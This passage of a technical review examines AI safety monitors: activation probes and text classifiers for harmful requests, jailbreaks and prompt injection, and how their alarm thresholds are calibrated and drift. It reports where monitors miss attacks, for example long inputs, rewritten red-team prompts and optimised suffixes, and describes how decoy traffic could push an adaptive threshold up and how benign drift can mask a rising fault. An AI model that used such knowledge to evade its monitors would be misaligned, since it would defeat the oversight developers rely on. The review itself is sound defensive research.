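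The label also made McKenzie and colleagues' task easier. A conversation counts as high-stakes if it could have serious consequences, whether or not anyone means harm. A clinical note about a dangerous illness qualifies, so its subject and vocabulary are legitimate clues. Subject and vocabulary are much less reliable clues to a harmful request, since a security engineer and an attacker may use the same terms.

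GPT-4o also labelled the training data and the six test sets, and the team dropped ambiguous cases from all of them. The inputs changed while the labelling rule stayed the same, which is the favourable case in the theory of distribution shift. The team checked samples by hand and found good agreement with GPT-4o. But the probes did worse on the datasets where human annotators agreed less, and no one can remove ambiguous inputs before they reach a deployed monitor.

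Some of the apparent disagreement comes from the choice of metric. Suppose the scores of harmful and harmless requests both follow normal distributions with the same spread. If the AUROC is 0.91, their averages are about 1.9 standard deviations apart. A threshold with a 1% false-positive rate is 2.33 standard deviations above the harmless average, or 0.43 standard deviations above the harmful average. Only about a third of harmful requests score that high. The 43% recall that McKenzie and colleagues measured at this false-positive rate is therefore unsurprising for a probe with an AUROC in the low 0.9s.

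That 43% also holds only if the threshold suits the new data. Wang and colleagues' probes kept the threshold from their training data, so any overall drop in scores directly reduced their recall. But the comparison with Dolly showed that many of the probes also no longer reliably ranked harmful requests above harmless ones, which no change of threshold or metric would have fixed.

McKenzie and colleagues found that a probe performed noticeably better after further training on as few as 32 labelled examples from the new setting. With more examples, it overtook Llama-3.3-70B, their strongest prompted text classifier. However, half of the added examples were high-stakes, and a developer who has never seen the dangerous inputs can't supply those.

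### Long inputs and rewritten attacks on Gemini

Kramár and colleagues separated several kinds of shift and reported a miss rate for each. Their training data covered short attacks and attacks spread over several turns, but not long inputs, existing jailbreaks or automated red-teaming prompts. (The red-teaming prompts are attacks that a language model had rewritten to make the request less obvious, with an automated check that they still led to harmful answers.)

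Each probe's threshold was chosen to minimise a weighted error on separate validation data. The weights were 50 for false alarms on ordinary benign prompts, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions. The validation data contained only ordinary benign prompts and short attacks, so only the first two weights affected the threshold. One extra percentage point of false alarms counted as much as ten extra points of missed attacks, which is reasonable when real attacks are very rare.

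The table shows the share of attacks that three of the probes missed. For comparison, it also shows the share that Gemini 2.5 Flash missed when prompted to judge the text. The last row shows false alarms.

| Test inputs | Similar data in training | Similar data used for threshold | Linear probe, averaged over tokens | Attention probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
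| Short attacks | Yes | Yes | 13.7% | 10.0% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Multi-turn attacks | Yes | No | 63.3% | 35.9% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Long-context attacks | No | No | 99.1% | 87.9% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Existing jailbreaks | No | No | 70.5% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Automated red-teaming prompts | No | No | 47.6% | 43.4% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| *False alarms on harmless long inputs* | No | No | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.7% |

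The three probes are within about five points of each other on short attacks, but on long-context attacks one misses 3.0% and the other two miss 87.9% and 99.1%. A reader could not predict this gap from the short-attack results alone.

The linear probe fails on long inputs because it averages over tokens. Suppose that ordinary code gets an average weighted sum of −2 per token and an attack gets 4, with no added constant. A 100-token attack by itself averages 4, which the sigmoid turns into a score of 0.98. If the same attack appears among 900,000 tokens of ordinary code, its tokens still average 4, but they make up only about one token in 9,000. The overall average is then −1.999, for a score of 0.119, which to three decimal places is the same score the code gets without the attack.

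An attention probe weights tokens unequally, but this helps less than one might expect. Even if each attack token had 150 times the weight of an ordinary one, the 100 attack tokens would account for only 1.6% of the total weight.

The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected takes a weighted average within every window of 10 consecutive tokens and uses the highest average. In the example, a window that falls inside the attack averages 4 no matter how much code surrounds the attack. A related design, max pooling, uses only the highest-scoring token for each of several sets of weights.

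Taking a maximum makes false alarms more likely on long inputs, because each additional token is another chance to cross the threshold. If one ordinary token in a million scored above the threshold by chance, independently of the others, a probe that used the highest token score would flag 0.1% of harmless 1,000-token requests but 59% of harmless 900,000-token ones. Probes on Gemini had a similar problem. One max-pooled variant caught every long-context attack and missed 3.9% of the red-teaming prompts, but it flagged 44% of harmless long inputs, and another variant flagged 82%. The selected probe flagged only 1.2%, probably because averaging over 10 tokens dampens isolated high scores.

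The best way to combine tokens depends on the task. McKenzie and colleagues got their best results from probes that drew on the whole conversation, and worse results from taking a maximum across tokens, because whether a situation is high-stakes often depends on context throughout the conversation. Choosing a window means assuming that the danger will be concentrated in a short passage.

Training an attention probe directly on long inputs also works. That probe missed only 1.3% of long-context attacks, but it cost 22 times as much to train and still missed 35.5% of the red-teaming prompts. The selected probe missed 42.5% of those prompts, hardly an improvement on the ordinary attention probe's 43.4%. Better pooling fixes a known problem, which is that the attack is a small part of a long input. A red-teaming prompt is unfamiliar throughout and may contain no short passage that looks like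 the attacks in training. Kramár and colleagues suspect that labelling errors account for some of the misses in their tests, but they still consider every method far from solving the task.

Their results also show that validation error is a poor guide to performance on unfamiliar inputs. They trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the version with the lowest validation error, but another version often did much better on the test sets. Overall averages are not much more reliable. The linear probe had a weighted test error of 6.2%, yet it missed 99.1% of one kind of attack.

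Attackers who adapt to a particular monitor test it harder than any fixed set of prompts does. Kramár and colleagues report that their techniques did not significantly reduce these attackers' success.

### Text classifiers on the same shifts

Gemini 2.5 Flash missed half as many red-teaming prompts as the selected probe and handled long inputs well, without training on examples of attacks for this task. The smaller Flash Lite, however, missed 55.4% of long-context attacks and 41.8% of the red-teaming prompts. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed more than Flash in every category of attack, including 33.9% of the red-teaming prompts, but raised fewer false alarms on harmless security questions. These models gave yes-or-no verdicts with no adjustable threshold, so Flash and Pro may differ partly because one flags inputs more readily than the other.

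Pro and the selected probe both flagged 6.7% of short, harmless security questions, which makes their miss rates easier to compare. The probe missed 8.6% of short attacks and Pro missed 16.0%. The probe also missed fewer long-context attacks and fewer existing jailbreaks, though its training data had included neither. Pro missed fewer multi-turn attacks (20.9% versus 26.3%) and fewer red-teaming prompts (33.9% versus 42.5%). Whether the probe had trained on a kind of attack therefore did not predict whether it would catch more of those attacks than Pro.

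Wang and colleagues found a far larger gap, in favour of the prompted models. When prompted to classify requests directly, three of the models they had probed flagged 96.5% to 99.8% of the requests in AdvBench and HarmBench as harmful, and almost none in Alpaca or Dolly. AdvBench and HarmBench have been public for years, so they may have been in the models' training data. Even so, a model that can identify a harmful request when prompted must be able to compute the relevant information, which the probes failed to pick up.

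A text classifier can fail in the same way as an activation probe if its training is narrow. McKenzie and colleagues trained some text classifiers on the same synthetic data as their probes. On a collection of chats from Anthropic, both had poor recall at low false-positive rates, and a prompted model did clearly better. The prompted model had the advantage of broad general training and had not been fitted to one small dataset.

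BELLS, a benchmark from a French AI safety centre, supports that reading. Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, compared five specialised detectors with six general-purpose language models that they simply prompted to call each request harmful or benign. They used 990 plain requests, a third of them harmful, and more than 5,000 disguised versions. GPT-4 caught about 87% of harmful requests in either form, and wrongly flagged 1.5% of benign ones. A detector called LLM Guard caught 79.9% of the disguised requests and 0.2% of the plain ones. (The paper's summary table has these two columns the other way round, but its results for each type of harm match the order given here.)

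LLM Guard had evidently learned to recognise when a request was disguised. The team's summary, also titled *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, describes specialised detectors that flagged anything inside a jailbreak template, even a request for a hot chocolate recipe. The comparison was a little unfair to some of these products, which were built to detect jailbreaks and not harmful content in general. But the BELLS score also helped them by ignoring false alarms on disguised but harmless requests.

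The successor benchmark, *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), filled that gap. It tested 33 systems, with more mixed results. The best specialised classifiers had caught up with general models on undisguised harmful content, where the leading systems of both kinds detected 93% to 96%. These classifiers also responded about five times faster. General models still did better on disguised requests, mostly because they raised fewer false alarms. The median false-positive rate on harmless disguised requests was 50.4% for specialised classifiers and 14.2% for general models. Lakera Guard had the highest detection rate, 95.3%, but flagged 81.9% of the harmless requests.

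General models also missed some kinds of attack. On the hardest disguise, the median detection rate across all systems was 11.6%. Newer and larger models mostly improved on their predecessors by flagging fewer harmless requests, and rarely by catching more attacks. Specialised detectors were better at spotting prompt injection, text planted in a document or web page to hijack a model that reads it. PIGuard caught 92.1% with a false-positive rate of 0.3%, while the best general model caught 69.2%. But the general models were told to look for harm, and might have done better if told to look for injected commands.

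Waibl and colleagues also found a reason to distrust good results on synthetic test data, which may be more familiar to a monitor than the test's builders realise. In their first run, a small Mistral model had a detection rate of 97%, far ahead of the other systems, but a related Mistral model had written the synthetic prompts. After they paraphrased those prompts with an unrelated model, the small Mistral model's rate dropped to 94%, while no other system's score changed much.

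Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, compared four probes and two text monitors on detecting harmful responses from Qwen2.5-32B, whereas the other tests in this section mostly concerned requests. On complete responses, the AUROCs were 0.982 for the best probe and 0.996 for the best text monitor. Given one harmful and one harmless response, the probe scored the harmless one higher in 1.8% of pairs, more than four times as often as the text monitor. The text monitor needed several hundred thousand times as much extra computation.

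The two text monitors that Guan and colleagues tested scored 0.995 and 0.996 on complete responses. When they judged responses that the model was still writing, Qwen3Guard-Stream, a ready-made monitor designed for partial text, caught 94.8% of harmful responses, while a general language model that the team had fine-tuned for the task caught 57.5%. A probe that averaged over a moving window caught 91.3%, with fewer false alarms than either text monitor. As with the long-context attacks on Gemini, monitors with nearly identical scores on one kind of input performed very differently on another.

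The probes' thresholds were less stable than those of the text monitors. Guan and colleagues set every threshold to give a 1% false-positive rate on complete responses in a calibration set. On the test responses, the text monitors' rates were 0.2% and 2.1%, while the four probes' rates ranged from 2.5% to 6.8%.

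## Alarm thresholds set on benign traffic

The standard way to set a threshold from benign scores alone gives a mathematical guarantee about the false-positive rate but none about recall. Even the false-positive guarantee can fail when live traffic differs from the calibration set.

### The quantile rule

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) sets out the method, which belongs to a family of techniques called conformal prediction. To get a false-positive rate of at most α, developers

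1. collect n benign examples that played no part in training the monitor
2. score them and sort the scores from lowest to highest
3. set the threshold at the score in position k, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up
4. raise an alarm for any new input that scores above the threshold.

With 999 examples and a target of 1%, k is 990, so the threshold is the tenth-highest score. For the ten benign requests in the earlier worked example, a target of 20% gives k = 9 and a threshold of 0.60. A target of 5% gives k = 11, but there are only ten scores, so no finite threshold qualifies and the monitor can never raise an alarm.

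The guarantee assumes that a new benign input is exchangeable with the calibration examples. The new score is then equally likely to have any rank among all n + 1 scores. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks among the top n + 1 − k, which has probability (n + 1 − k)/(n + 1). The choice of k keeps this probability at or below α. Without ties, the probability is less than 1/(n + 1) below α, and ties can only lower it.

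That argument does not involve dangerous inputs, and it holds for any score. A monitor that gave each request a random number would meet the 1% false-positive target but catch only 1% of dangerous requests. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) proves a similar false-positive guarantee for its detector and notes that the guarantee does not limit the share of unsafe inputs the detector misses.

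*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) emphasises that the guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets a developer might have drawn. Because a developer has only one, with 999 examples and a 1% target, the true false-positive rate will usually be between 0.5% and 1.7%, and it will stay the same until the threshold is changed. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016) simulated 1,000 datasets and set each threshold so that at most 5% of the benign examples in that dataset scored above it. The true false-positive rate exceeded 5% about half the time.

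They fix this by raising the threshold enough that the true rate exceeds α with probability at most δ. The highest available threshold is the top benign score. The true rate then exceeds α only if all n examples came from the lowest-scoring 1 − α of benign inputs, which has probability (1 − α)ⁿ. If δ is 5%, developers therefore need at least 59 independent benign examples for a 5% target, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%.

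*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) gives the figure of 59 and warns that recall cannot be inferred from it. One experiment had only 23 independent benign cases for calibration, too few even for a 10% target, so the threshold was infinite and the monitor raised no alarms. Gao did not report the resulting false-positive rate of zero as a success.

The independence assumption matters because an AI agent may make many requests during one task. If each request has a 5% chance of a false alarm, independently of the others, a harmless task of ten requests has a 40% chance of at least one. To limit interrupted tasks, developers can take the highest score in each calibration task and apply the quantile rule to those maxima. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) does this for robots, taking one maximum per successful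 episode. The calibration set then contains only one score per task or episode.

A limit on the overall false alarm rate can also hide high rates for particular groups. If a tenth of traffic is security work and all the false alarms fall there, a 1% overall rate means a 10% rate for security engineers. Developers can fix this by setting a separate threshold for each group they can identify, though each group needs enough calibration examples of its own.

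### Bounding misses instead of false alarms

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, apply a more general technique, risk control, to text that a model is still writing. A verifier produces a safety score after each token, reasoning step or turn. Low scores mean danger here, so the monitor raises an alarm the first time the score drops below a threshold λ. The main version bounds the false-alarm rate, counting any alarm during a safe output as a false one. From n outputs labelled safe, it picks the largest λ for which

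(number of safe outputs that trigger an alarm + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε

where ε is the highest acceptable rate. With 999 safe outputs and a 1% limit, this allows nine alarms, just as the quantile rule does. A stricter version keeps the rate below ε for all but a fraction δ of possible calibration sets.

In an appendix, Schirmer and colleagues bound the other error, missed unsafe outputs. They count the misses among n₀ outputs labelled unsafe and choose the smallest λ for which (misses + 1)/(n₀ + 1) is at most ε. A 5% limit on misses requires at least 19 unsafe examples, even if the monitor catches them all.

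Nineteen examples are not many, but it is harder to ensure that future dangerous outputs are exchangeable with the ones already collected. No one can promise that about attackers who have yet to appear. Schirmer and colleagues tested this version on wrong answers to maths problems, which are easy to collect. One of the two models they monitored got 74% of the problems wrong. The miss rate stayed within its limit, but there were many false alarms when the limit was strict.

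The same false-alarm guarantee held in all their other experiments, but recall depended on the verifier. On one set of harmful outputs, a verifier trained for the task caught nearly all of them. On another, recall with Llama Guard, a general safety classifier, stayed below 80%. In maths, at a false-alarm rate of about 30%, a dedicated checker caught over 90% of wrong answers, while the model's own token probabilities caught around half.

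### When ordinary traffic is not like the calibration set

Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested whether thresholds set on tidy benign prompts still work with real users. They ran five jailbreak detectors on four open chat models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, using attacks from twelve families of jailbreak. Four of the detectors use the model's internal computations, and the fifth measures how improbable the text is. The detector they examined most closely, MTK, compares a prompt's activations with those of 1,600 benign and malicious reference prompts.

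The thresholds were first set for a 5% false-positive rate using 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. On ToxicChat, which contains prompts from real users, MTK's rate was 11.6% to 27.2%, depending on the chat model, and a linear probe's was 12.4% to 19.8%. Chance variation in the 200 calibration prompts could explain a rate of up to about 9%, but not these rates. Calibrating MTK on 200 ToxicChat prompts instead of 200 Dolly prompts gave a lower rate, so the small sample wasn't the cause either.

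One reason is that MTK's reference set and the probe's training data both contained other prompts from Dolly. The calibration prompts were not in either set, but they resembled the benign prompts that were, so they received low scores and pulled the threshold down. Keeping exact duplicates out of the calibration set is evidently not enough to make it exchangeable with live traffic.

Tehabsim and colleagues recalibrated MTK on about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts, which gave it a false-alarm rate of 3.2% to 5.4% on other ToxicChat prompts. Its average recall across the twelve families fell from 96.5% to 57.0% on Llama-2 and from 93.3% to 74.2% on Llama-3. The earlier 96.5% on Llama-2 relied on a threshold that also flagged 23.6% of real users' harmless prompts.

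A threshold can also end up too high. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) set thresholds for several prompt-injection detectors at a 1% false-positive rate on standalone prompts, then ran them on emails and tables. ProtectAI-v2, a small specialised classifier, flagged 39.7% of the harmless documents. A general language model prompted to act as a judge flagged only 0.1% of them, a tenth of the target rate. The judge also missed 80.5% of injections that told the model to do something like reply in code or in another language, but a developer who tested it only on harmless documents would have seen just the lower false-positive rate, which looks like an improvement.

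*PIDS-Bench* (2026) found both missed attacks and false alarms in its tests of injection detectors. One detector's recall fell sharply on code while its false-positive rate stayed low. Another flagged an average of 91.8% of harmless prompts when they opened with text that imitated an instruction.

Recalibrating the threshold works well when dangerous inputs still score very differently from benign ones. *SpecGuard* (2026), a method for detecting inputs that activate a hidden backdoor in a model, uses a statistic that is normally high and drops when the backdoor is active. The statistic averaged about 0.83 on clean maths problems and 0.68 on clean summaries, so a cutoff of 0.75 chosen on maths would have flagged most summaries. But inputs that triggered the backdoor averaged far below clean inputs of every type, so a cutoff chosen on the type of traffic being monitored should catch most of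 them with few false alarms.

Weighted conformal methods can adjust a threshold for a change in traffic if the density ratio between the old and new traffic is known. Updating the underlying model can also spoil the calibration, even if the traffic stays the same.

Live traffic used for calibration may itself contain attacks. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) shows that outliers left in a supposedly clean calibration set make the threshold too conservative, so false alarms fall below the target rate and detections tend to fall too. This hardly matters if one request in a million is an attack. But suppose the target false-alarm rate is 0.1%, attacks make up 0.2% of the calibration traffic, and every attack scores higher than every benign request. The threshold then falls in the middle of the attack scores and misses half the attacks, although a slightly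 lower threshold would separate the two groups perfectly.

### High AUROC with almost no recall

One of the twelve attack families, SAA, wraps a harmful request in a fixed template and adds an optimised suffix. After recalibration on real users' prompts, MTK had an AUROC of 0.918 for this family on Llama-3 but detected 1 of the 500 attacks (recall 0.002).

The two figures are compatible because AUROC rewards an attack for scoring above most benign prompts, while the threshold requires it to score above nearly all of them. This invented set of scores gives almost the same result:

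| Score | Benign prompts | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.6 | 900 | 0 |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 50 | 499 |
| Above 0.7 | 50 | 1 |

A threshold of 0.7 flags 5% of benign prompts and only one attack in 500. The AUROC is still about 0.925, because each attack in the middle row scores higher than 92.5% of all benign prompts: the 900 in the row above and, on average, half of the 50 in its own row. Lowering the threshold to 0.6 would catch every attack but would double the false-positive rate to 10%.

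Suppose a monitor flags a fraction α of benign inputs and catches a fraction r of attacks. An attack it misses can outscore at most the 1 − α of benign inputs at or below the threshold, while one it catches can outscore all of them, so the AUROC can be as high as 1 − α(1 − r). A monitor that catches no attacks can therefore still have an AUROC of 0.95 at a false-positive rate of 5%, and 0.999 at the 0.1% rate used to compare monitors in *Constitutional Classifiers++*.

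Real scores may allow higher recall than the worst case. If benign and attack scores had followed normal curves of equal spread, an AUROC of 0.918 would have meant a recall of about 55% at MTK's actual false-positive rate on Llama-3. The SAA scores were too tightly bunched to fit that assumption. On Llama-2, recall on SAA jumped from 11.4% to 100% as the false-positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%, much as in the table.

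The published SAA prompts all contain the same underlying request, which might have caused the bunching, so Tehabsim and colleagues built 850 SAA prompts with different requests. On Llama-3, MTK caught 0.7% of them with the suffix and 96.9% without it, so the suffix was enough to bring most of these attacks below the threshold.

With a stricter target of 1%, the highest average recall over the twelve families for any internal detector on any model was 41.6%, from a linear probe on Llama-3. On the same model, MTK had a higher average AUROC than the probe (0.962 against 0.938) but an average recall of only 17.4%. The detector of improbable text had an average AUROC of only 0.595, but it caught every published SAA attack on Llama-3 because their suffixes are so unusual.

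These tests used published attacks that nobody had tuned against the detectors, so a determined attacker would probably do better. Tehabsim and colleagues also had to adapt two of the detectors for some of the chat models, which may have weakened those detectors. Recall here is the share of attack prompts that a detector catches, including prompts that would not have produced a harmful answer.

Replacing 200 of MTK's malicious reference prompts with SAA-style ones raised recall for SAA on Llama-3 from 0.2% to 100%. The change requires examples of the attack, and it lowered average recall on the other eleven families from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, it reduced recall for SAA and cut the average for the other families from 47.2% to 9.5%.

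Gao found a similar gap in an agent that reads web pages, emails and other tool results, some of which contain injected commands. A probe predicted whether the agent would obey the injected command with an AUROC of 0.922. At the threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the command at least once in ten attempts. Two related monitors with thresholds set for a 10% false-alarm rate had rates of 18.7% and 20.0% on the test tasks. Gao calculates that chance alone would produce a rate of at least 18.7% about 0.2% of the time.

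This also complicates Biswas's diagnosis of the language-model judge. The judge had an AUROC of 0.909 on the injections it mostly missed, and Biswas concludes that it could tell attacks from benign documents and only its threshold was wrong. The threshold was certainly too high, but at a false-positive rate of 1%, an AUROC of 0.909 is compatible with any recall from zero to about 92%. Lowering the threshold to reach that rate might therefore have caught most of the attacks or very few.

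### A threshold with no calibration alarms

The natural response to too many false alarms is to raise the threshold. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (Xiao, 2026) shows how much this can reduce recall. Xiao passed emails along a chain of three AI agents. One email contained an injected instruction to do a small sum and forward the procedure. Xiao counted the first agent's reply as dangerous if both later agents then did the sum with fresh numbers. The monitor, DonkeyRail, scored each reply by how closely its wording matched the emails the agent had retrieved.

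At the default threshold of 0.5, DonkeyRail caught 11 of 19 dangerous replies and flagged 70 of 192 legitimate ones. Many users had asked the agent to quote an email or reuse a template, and such replies closely match their source. Xiao then used 192 other legitimate replies to set a new threshold, under a rule that allowed at most three false alarms. The new threshold produced no false alarms, but it caught only 1 of the 19 dangerous replies.

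The new threshold did not even keep false alarms low. On request templates and email formats that were not in the calibration set, the monitor flagged 15 of 192 legitimate replies (7.8%). When a second model wrote the replies, the monitor flagged 69 of 192. In an earlier run, where the calibration and test replies shared templates, the recalibrated monitor raised no false alarms but missed all 13 dangerous replies.

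Nineteen replies are a small sample, they all carry the same instruction, and Xiao deliberately made half of the legitimate tasks involve copying. But the reason for the failure is clear enough. Legitimate copying scored higher than most of the dangerous replies, so any threshold high enough to avoid flagging the copying also missed those replies.

### Thresholds that follow live traffic

Since ordinary traffic keeps changing, developers may want a threshold that adjusts itself. Atarmla (2026), in *The Price of Self-Calibration*, analyses a simple version with the update

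q(t+1) = q(t) + g(e(t) − a)

Here t numbers the inputs, and q(t) is the threshold when input t arrives. e(t) is 1 if that input triggers an alarm and 0 otherwise, a is the target alarm rate, and g is the gain, which controls the size of each adjustment. The update requires no labels. With a = 0.1 and g = 0.05, an alarm raises the threshold by 0.045 and any other input lowers it by 0.005, so these changes cancel out when one input in ten triggers an alarm.

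*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021) had proposed a closely related method, which adjusts a confidence level instead of the threshold. According to the paper, the main trade-off in choosing the gain is that a larger one follows changes more quickly but makes the method less stable.

To see what the update guarantees, rearrange it as e(t) − a = (q(t+1) − q(t))/g and add up both sides over T inputs. On the right, every threshold between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel:

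number of alarms − aT = (q(T+1) − q(1)) / g

The left side is the number of alarms beyond the target. As long as the threshold stays within a fixed range, the right side stays bounded as T grows, so the long-run alarm rate must approach a. This is true for any scores, including useless ones.

Suppose every score jumps by d and stays there, as might happen if an AI agent began to misbehave in all its work. Alarms become more frequent, which raises the threshold until it is d higher than it would otherwise have been. Scores are then as far from the threshold as they would have been without the jump, so the alarm rate returns to a. By the equation above, this shift takes about d/g extra alarms, or about 40 if d = 2 and g = 0.05.

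Atarmla proves that the total number of extra alarms is within one of d/g, and equals d/g exactly when d is a whole multiple of g. Each of 50 simulated runs with these values produced exactly 40 extra alarms. Further misbehaviour adds no more extra alarms, however long it continues.

A slow rise in scores spreads those alarms over many inputs. If scores increase by c with every input, keeping the threshold in step takes c/g extra alarms per input, so the alarm rate settles at a + c/g (provided that this is below 1). With c = 0.0005, the rate is 11% instead of 10%. After 16,000 inputs, the scores have risen by 8, or eight standard deviations of their normal variation in Atarmla's simulations, and the monitor has raised about 1,760 alarms, only 160 more than usual. In one simulation, a sudden jump of four standard deviations briefly pushed the alarm rate to 26%, while a slow rise of eight never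 took it above 14%.

Monitoring the alarm rate more closely helps somewhat in detecting drift. Each alarm raises the threshold and makes the next alarm less likely, so the rate fluctuates less than it would if alarms were independent. Over 800 inputs, its standard deviation is 0.4 percentage points, while the usual formula, which assumes independence, gives 1.06. In a simulated test of drifts that added 1.6 points to the alarm rate, a detector using the correct figure caught all of them, and one using the usual formula caught 12%. Developers could also simply plot the threshold, where a rise of eight standard deviations would be obvious.

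A monitor's scores alone may not show whether a rise in them is harmless. Suppose benign scores can drift by up to v per input in either direction, and a detector must keep its false-alarm rate low under every such drift. If benign scores are falling by v per input while a fault adds 2v per input, the observed scores rise by v per input, exactly as they would if benign scores were drifting upwards by v with no fault. Since the detector must rarely raise an alarm on the harmless drift, it must rarely raise one on the fault either. Atarmla calls the faults that a detector can miss in this way its blind set, and shows that here the set consists of every fault that changes the scores by at most 2v per input, however large the fault eventually becomes.

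This is a worst case, since it requires a harmless drift that happens to mask the fault. It also assumes that the detector has only the scores. With labels on a sample of inputs, the detector could tell the two situations apart.

Faults that raise every score are only part of the problem. If one request in a million is dangerous, those requests barely affect an adaptive threshold. It settles near the score that the target fraction of all traffic exceeds, regardless of the recall at that level. Attackers may also be able to raise the threshold. With a target of 0.1% and 10 million requests a day, it settles where about 10,000 requests trigger alarms. An attacker who kept sending more than 10,000 harmless but high-scoring decoys a day could eventually push the threshold into the range of the decoys' scores, and an attack that scored lower would then trigger no alarm. Axelsson described much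 the same weakness in intrusion detectors that learn what is normal from their users.

Adaptation works much better when the feedback records the error that matters. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) tested a method that answers each ten-option question with a set of options meant to omit the right answer at most 10% of the time. When the questions shifted towards philosophy, sets based on a fixed threshold omitted it 48.6% of the time. The adaptive version omitted it only 10.7% of the time, by keeping nearly nine of the ten options on average. Such adaptive methods learn after each question whether their set contained the right answer. A safety monitor doesn't get this feedback when it misses an attack, unless someone finds the attack by other means.

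## Carrying a monitor over to an updated or different model

Developers also change the model that a monitor watches. A text classifier can keep reading the new model's inputs and outputs, but a probe's weights apply to particular activations, and an activation may mean something different in the new model.

In the first worked example, a probe with weights 2 and −1 gave a three-token request a score of 0.73. Suppose a new model computes the same two activations for every token, but in the opposite order. It holds the same information, but the old probe gives the request a score of 0.5. Independently trained models differ by much more than the order of their activations. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) reports that ordinary probes did no better than chance when moved between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, even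 though the two models have the same number of layers and the same number of activations per layer.

An update to an existing model is a milder change, because the updated model's training starts from the old weights. Developers can leave the probe and its threshold unchanged, keep the probe but reset the threshold, or translate the new model's activations into the old model's. They can also train a new probe if they still have labelled examples of dangerous inputs.

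### Frozen probes after an update

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two open models, updated the models in up to 12 ways, and retested the unchanged probes. Some updates used quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely so that it takes fewer computing resources to run. Others used LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights, or QLoRA, which does the same on a quantized model. The 2,520 test cases covered four monitoring tasks and six layers.

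Quantization lowered AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 0.8% to 3.3% of cases, depending on the type, compared with 43% of cases after LoRA and 54% after QLoRA. About one in seven fine-tuned cases ended with an AUROC below 0.70. The results also depended heavily on the task. Probes for personal information had large drops in 57% of cases, while probes for requests that a model should refuse had them in 8%.

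The drop in AUROC can understate how much worse a monitor performs after a model update. For probes that detect harmful requests, Duan found a median loss of only 0.024 in AUROC but 10 percentage points in recall at a 1% false-positive rate. The updated models had mostly kept the relevant information, since new probes trained on them in 42 cases recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC.

Tsatsos found much smaller losses after what sounds like a larger change to the model. He applied probes from four base models, unchanged, to the chat versions of those models and to versions distilled from a stronger model (trained on its written reasoning). AUROC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027 on XSTest and between −0.015 and +0.053 on OR-Bench, even though the "safety direction", which runs from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one, had rotated by 17° to 35°.

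A rotation of that size preserves most of the probe's separation between the two classes. If the safety direction turns by an angle θ away from the probe's weights and nothing else changes, the probe keeps a share cos θ of the separation, which is 87% for 30°. With normally distributed scores, a probe with an AUROC of 0.93 would drop only to 0.90, though its recall at a 1% false-positive rate would fall further, from about 41% to 30%. The probes on the distilled models kept 88% to 98% of the separation, more than this calculation predicts, probably because part of the rotation was in directions that the probe does not use. The size of the rotation did not predict the change in AUROC.

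*I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports a much more alarming result, from an experiment that didn't update a model. The researchers trained a classifier on a language model's embeddings of toxic and harmless online comments (each embedding is a text's list of activations, scaled to length 1). They then added artificial drift to the embeddings of the test comments. AUROC fell from 85% to 50%, which is chance, but the classifier's average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. The classifier was more than 80% confident in 72% of its errors.

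This is an example of a silent failure. Random noise added to an embedding shifts the classifier's score by a random amount, which can put the score on the wrong side of the boundary and at least as far from it as before. The classifier is then wrong but still confident, so a developer who tracks average confidence sees only a modest dip.

The experiment is much weaker evidence of how often real updates do this. Sahoo and colleagues' formula adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each of an embedding's 896 entries. That noise has a length of about 0.02 × √896 = 0.6, enough to turn an embedding of length 1 by about 31°, although they describe the drift as about 1°. In the models that Tsatsos tested, distillation turned the activations of individual prompts by a similar amount, roughly 16° to 38°, and AUROC barely changed. A real update changes similar prompts in similar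 ways, whereas independent noise scatters them. Sahoo and colleagues also report near-chance results after adding one fixed vector to every embedding, which is puzzling, since that should move all of a linear classifier's scores by nearly the same amount. They acknowledge in an appendix that real updates may drift differently.

### A frozen threshold can fail while AUROC holds

A monitor's old threshold can stop working after a model update even if its AUROC holds steady. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, ran 18 tests of this on 16 updates of public models, testing two of the updates on two datasets each. They trained each probe on the old model and set its threshold so that about 1% of benign prompts triggered an alarm. Then they ran the same probe on the new model with the same threshold.

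The false-positive rate at least doubled in 10 of the 18 tests and fell by more than half in one. AUROC never moved by more than 0.0058, and by Duan's criteria none of the 18 probes would count as stale. Five of the tests show the range:

| Update | False-positive rate, new ÷ old | Recall, old → new | AUROC, old → new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base to chat model | 17.4 | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
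| Gemma-2-9B, base to chat model | 6.8 | 41.3% → 68.1% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
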